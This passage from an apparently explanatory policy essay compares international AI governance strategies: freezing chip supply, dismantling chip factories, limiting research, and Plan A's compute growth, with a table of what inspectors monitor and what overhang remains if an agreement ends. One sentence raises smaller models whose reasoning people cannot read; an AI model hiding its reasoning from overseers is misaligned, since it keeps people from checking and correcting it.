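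### The opposite strategy: fewer chips and slow algorithms

Forethought leans towards reversing Plan A. Governments would ban new chip factories and stop compute from growing, then let algorithms improve slowly. The main advantage is that fewer chips could be misused if the agreement failed. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because a country with few chips can build more later, while one with thousands of data centers will be very reluctant to destroy them.

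Someone from Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, proposed a similar variant called "Plan A*" in the AI Futures Project discussion. It would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms keep improving, though much more slowly. The person who proposed it thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Whether the cap could reach its practical floor depends on how much algorithmic progress needs compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, with the values used earlier, efficiency would rise about 12-fold in ten years if compute for experiments stayed level, so a developer would still need about 2,400 chips to reach the danger level in the first table. If a growing number of human researchers kept efficiency rising by 35% a year (g = 1.35), a single chip would be enough after about 34 years. But if AI systems can replace most experiments with better reasoning, algorithms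 could keep improving quickly on the existing chips, and the cap might reach its practical floor in only a few years.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raises two objections. Software progress is less predictable than growth in compute, because someone might discover a method that learns from far less data. Governments would also have to agree on which research was acceptable, which is harder than agreeing on a number of chips. Forethought concedes that new software is more likely than new hardware to reach secret projects. It adds that more compute lets developers use large models whose written reasoning people can follow, and that these are probably safer than smaller models that reason in a form people can't read.

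In a more extreme version, governments would dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips by destroying many existing chips, the factories and the factories' machines. The commenter who proposed this in the discussion of Plan A guesses that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so a collapse of the agreement would be much less urgent.

AI Futures Project says this may be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could give its owner a large advantage if few other chips existed, whereas it would matter little among billions. The commenter replies that governments serious enough to destroy their own factories would probably not start such projects, and that hidden chips would wear out within about five years. Neither side has much evidence, since no government has ever dismantled an industry this valuable by agreement.

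### What each strategy has to monitor, and what it leaves behind

The last column of this table shows how much effective compute a country could use after ten years if the agreement ended, as a multiple of what it could use at the start. The figures are illustrative and assume that research restrictions make algorithms improve ten times more slowly.

| Strategy | What inspectors have to monitor | What remains if the agreement ends |
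|---|---|---|
| Limit research as well as training | Researchers, their projects and large groups of chips | 3 times, or 3,000 times if the stock of chips doubles every year |
| Plan A | Nearly all AI chips, robot and chip factories, and the methods used in training | 10,000 times, or about the starting amount plus better algorithms if both sides destroy the new chips |
| Fewer chips, slow algorithms | Chip factories, existing chips and, to some extent, research | 12 to 20 times, or far more if AI systems speed up research without extra compute |

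Research limits leave the smallest overhang, but only if governments also stop the stock of chips from growing. These limits require the most intrusive monitoring of people, and inspectors can't count ideas. Plan A mostly requires monitoring hardware, which is easier, but its safety after a collapse depends on governments carrying out an extremely costly threat. If they might not carry it out, restricting chips is safer, at least while experiments still need a lot of compute.

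How much compute growth to allow depends largely on how long an agreement is likely to last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for rejecting a complete pause: it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the risk that a secret project succeeds grows with time. An agreement expected to last only a few years should therefore leave as little overhang as possible, which counts against Plan A's rapid growth in compute. If governments trusted one another to keep an agreement for decades, they would have more reason to let compute grow and use it for safety research and the economy.

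A government doesn't have to choose among the three strategies now. All of them need a reliable count of AI chips, and counting gets harder as chips spread to more owners. Governments could also freeze chip supply first and later allow growth under permits if they found that they could detect violations quickly. Moving from Plan A to a freeze would be much harder once people's incomes depended on the permits.
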